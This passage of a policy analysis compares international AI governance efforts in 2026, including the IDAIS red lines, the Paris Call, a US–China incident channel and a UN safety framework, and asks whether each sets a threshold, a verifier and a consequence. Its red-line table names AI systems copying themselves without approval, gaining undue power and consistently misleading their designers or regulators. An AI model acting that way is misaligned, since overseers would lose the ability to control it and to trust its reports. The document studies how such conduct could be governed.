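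The call demands a working agreement by the end of 2026, which was unrealistic even by the organisers' own plan. The steps they suggest for that date, a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers, would only begin negotiations. They point out that the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 succeeded without the largest military powers. That precedent is weaker for an AI agreement, because countries that joined the treaty could give up their own mines, whereas most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China.

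### The scientists' five lines

Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed five specific lines, including the one on self-replication, at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The table summarizes the list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds the main question an official would have to settle for each line.

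| No AI system should | What remains undecided |
|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Whether one general approval covers thousands of later steps |
| Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | What "unduly" means |
| Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | How much help is "substantial", and for whom |
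| Be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | How much loss is "serious" |
| Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

To enforce these lines, the scientists suggested that governments register models above certain compute or capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their models would not cross a line. OpenAI accepted this burden of proof when it restricted Astra on suspicion. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Restricting market access would give smaller countries some influence over developers elsewhere, who want customers there.

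The red line on cyberattacks forbids AI from having the ability to carry them out, even if no one uses it. GPT-6 Astra probably crossed this line when it reached OpenAI's Critical level. The scientists who proposed the line had no authority to stop the model's release, and no government had adopted the line.

### What governments agreed in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call comes closer to a trigger than most diplomatic statements on AI, because it links a condition to an action. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The United States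 and China were not among the first signatories. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, considers the plan a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a treaty would take years while companies carried on, and that governments could already use European law and existing laws against hacking. He wants executives to face prison and their companies fines in the billions. His point about timing is strong, but prosecuting an executive after an attack would not warn a neighbouring country that it was at risk.

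Later that week, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (The News International, *US, China agree on AI 'communication channel' after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). They also planned a regular dialogue, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A channel can be useful even without a threshold, since either government can call about anything that worries it. But neither has published a definition of an incident, so nothing obliges them to call. After Chernobyl, Soviet officials could have telephoned neighbouring countries but told them nothing for more than two days.

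Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with the details of the channel on the agenda, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Before the meeting, Trump told other leaders that he opposed international regulation "or anything to control and stifle SI" (his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). Xi had called during the summer for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. China's summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published its own, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

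The meeting produced something close to a red line. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". That wording has the same weakness as "a whole bunch of chemical weapons", because each side can decide for itself which actions are major.

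The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France announced on 9 November, includes companies as well as governments. Ten AI developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026) describes the main commitments. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and will build ways to interrupt the models. Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents, including possible loss of control.

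These promises could supply much of the evidence needed for a trigger, but the signatories did not agree on a limit at which anyone must use the interruption mechanisms. The French announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). The French Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the *Global Call*, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power.

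The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Guterres was proposing a framework to help countries build their own safety institutions, which the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said was neither a treaty nor a regulation. Gill said many countries need help partly because low-income countries have six incident response teams, while high-income countries have 500. Guterres also wants independent oversight and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

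The table shows which of these proposals and agreements specify a threshold, somebody to check it and a consequence for crossing it.

| Proposal or agreement | Threshold | Verifier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call* | Examples only | Proposes an international body | Proposes national penalties |
| IDAIS statement | Five lines, without numbers | Proposes an international audit | Proposes loss of market access |
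| Norway and Finland's call | Mentions thresholds but sets none | Proposes an institution | Proposes a meeting of states |
| US–China channel | None published | None published | None published |
| US–China understanding on military AI | "Major military actions", undefined | None announced | None announced |
| Paris Call | No shared limit | Independent evaluators | None |
| UN framework | None announced | Independent oversight, without details | None announced |

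None of the agreements among governments has all three. Trump's opposition makes penalties unlikely while he is in office, but a meeting of states requires little and restricts nobody, so governments could tie one to a sensitive threshold. For example, they could agree to meet within a week whenever a developer reports that it cannot rule out that a model has reached the developer's own highest danger level. Under that rule, they would have met by 14 August 2026, almost three weeks before OpenAI released Astra. But a developer could avoid the meeting by reporting nothing or by raising the threshold for its highest level.

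Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres has asked countries to develop his framework within a year, or by about November 2027. OpenAI reached its Critical level for cyberattack less than 18 months after defining it, so negotiators who base thresholds on today's models may finish after newer models have crossed them.
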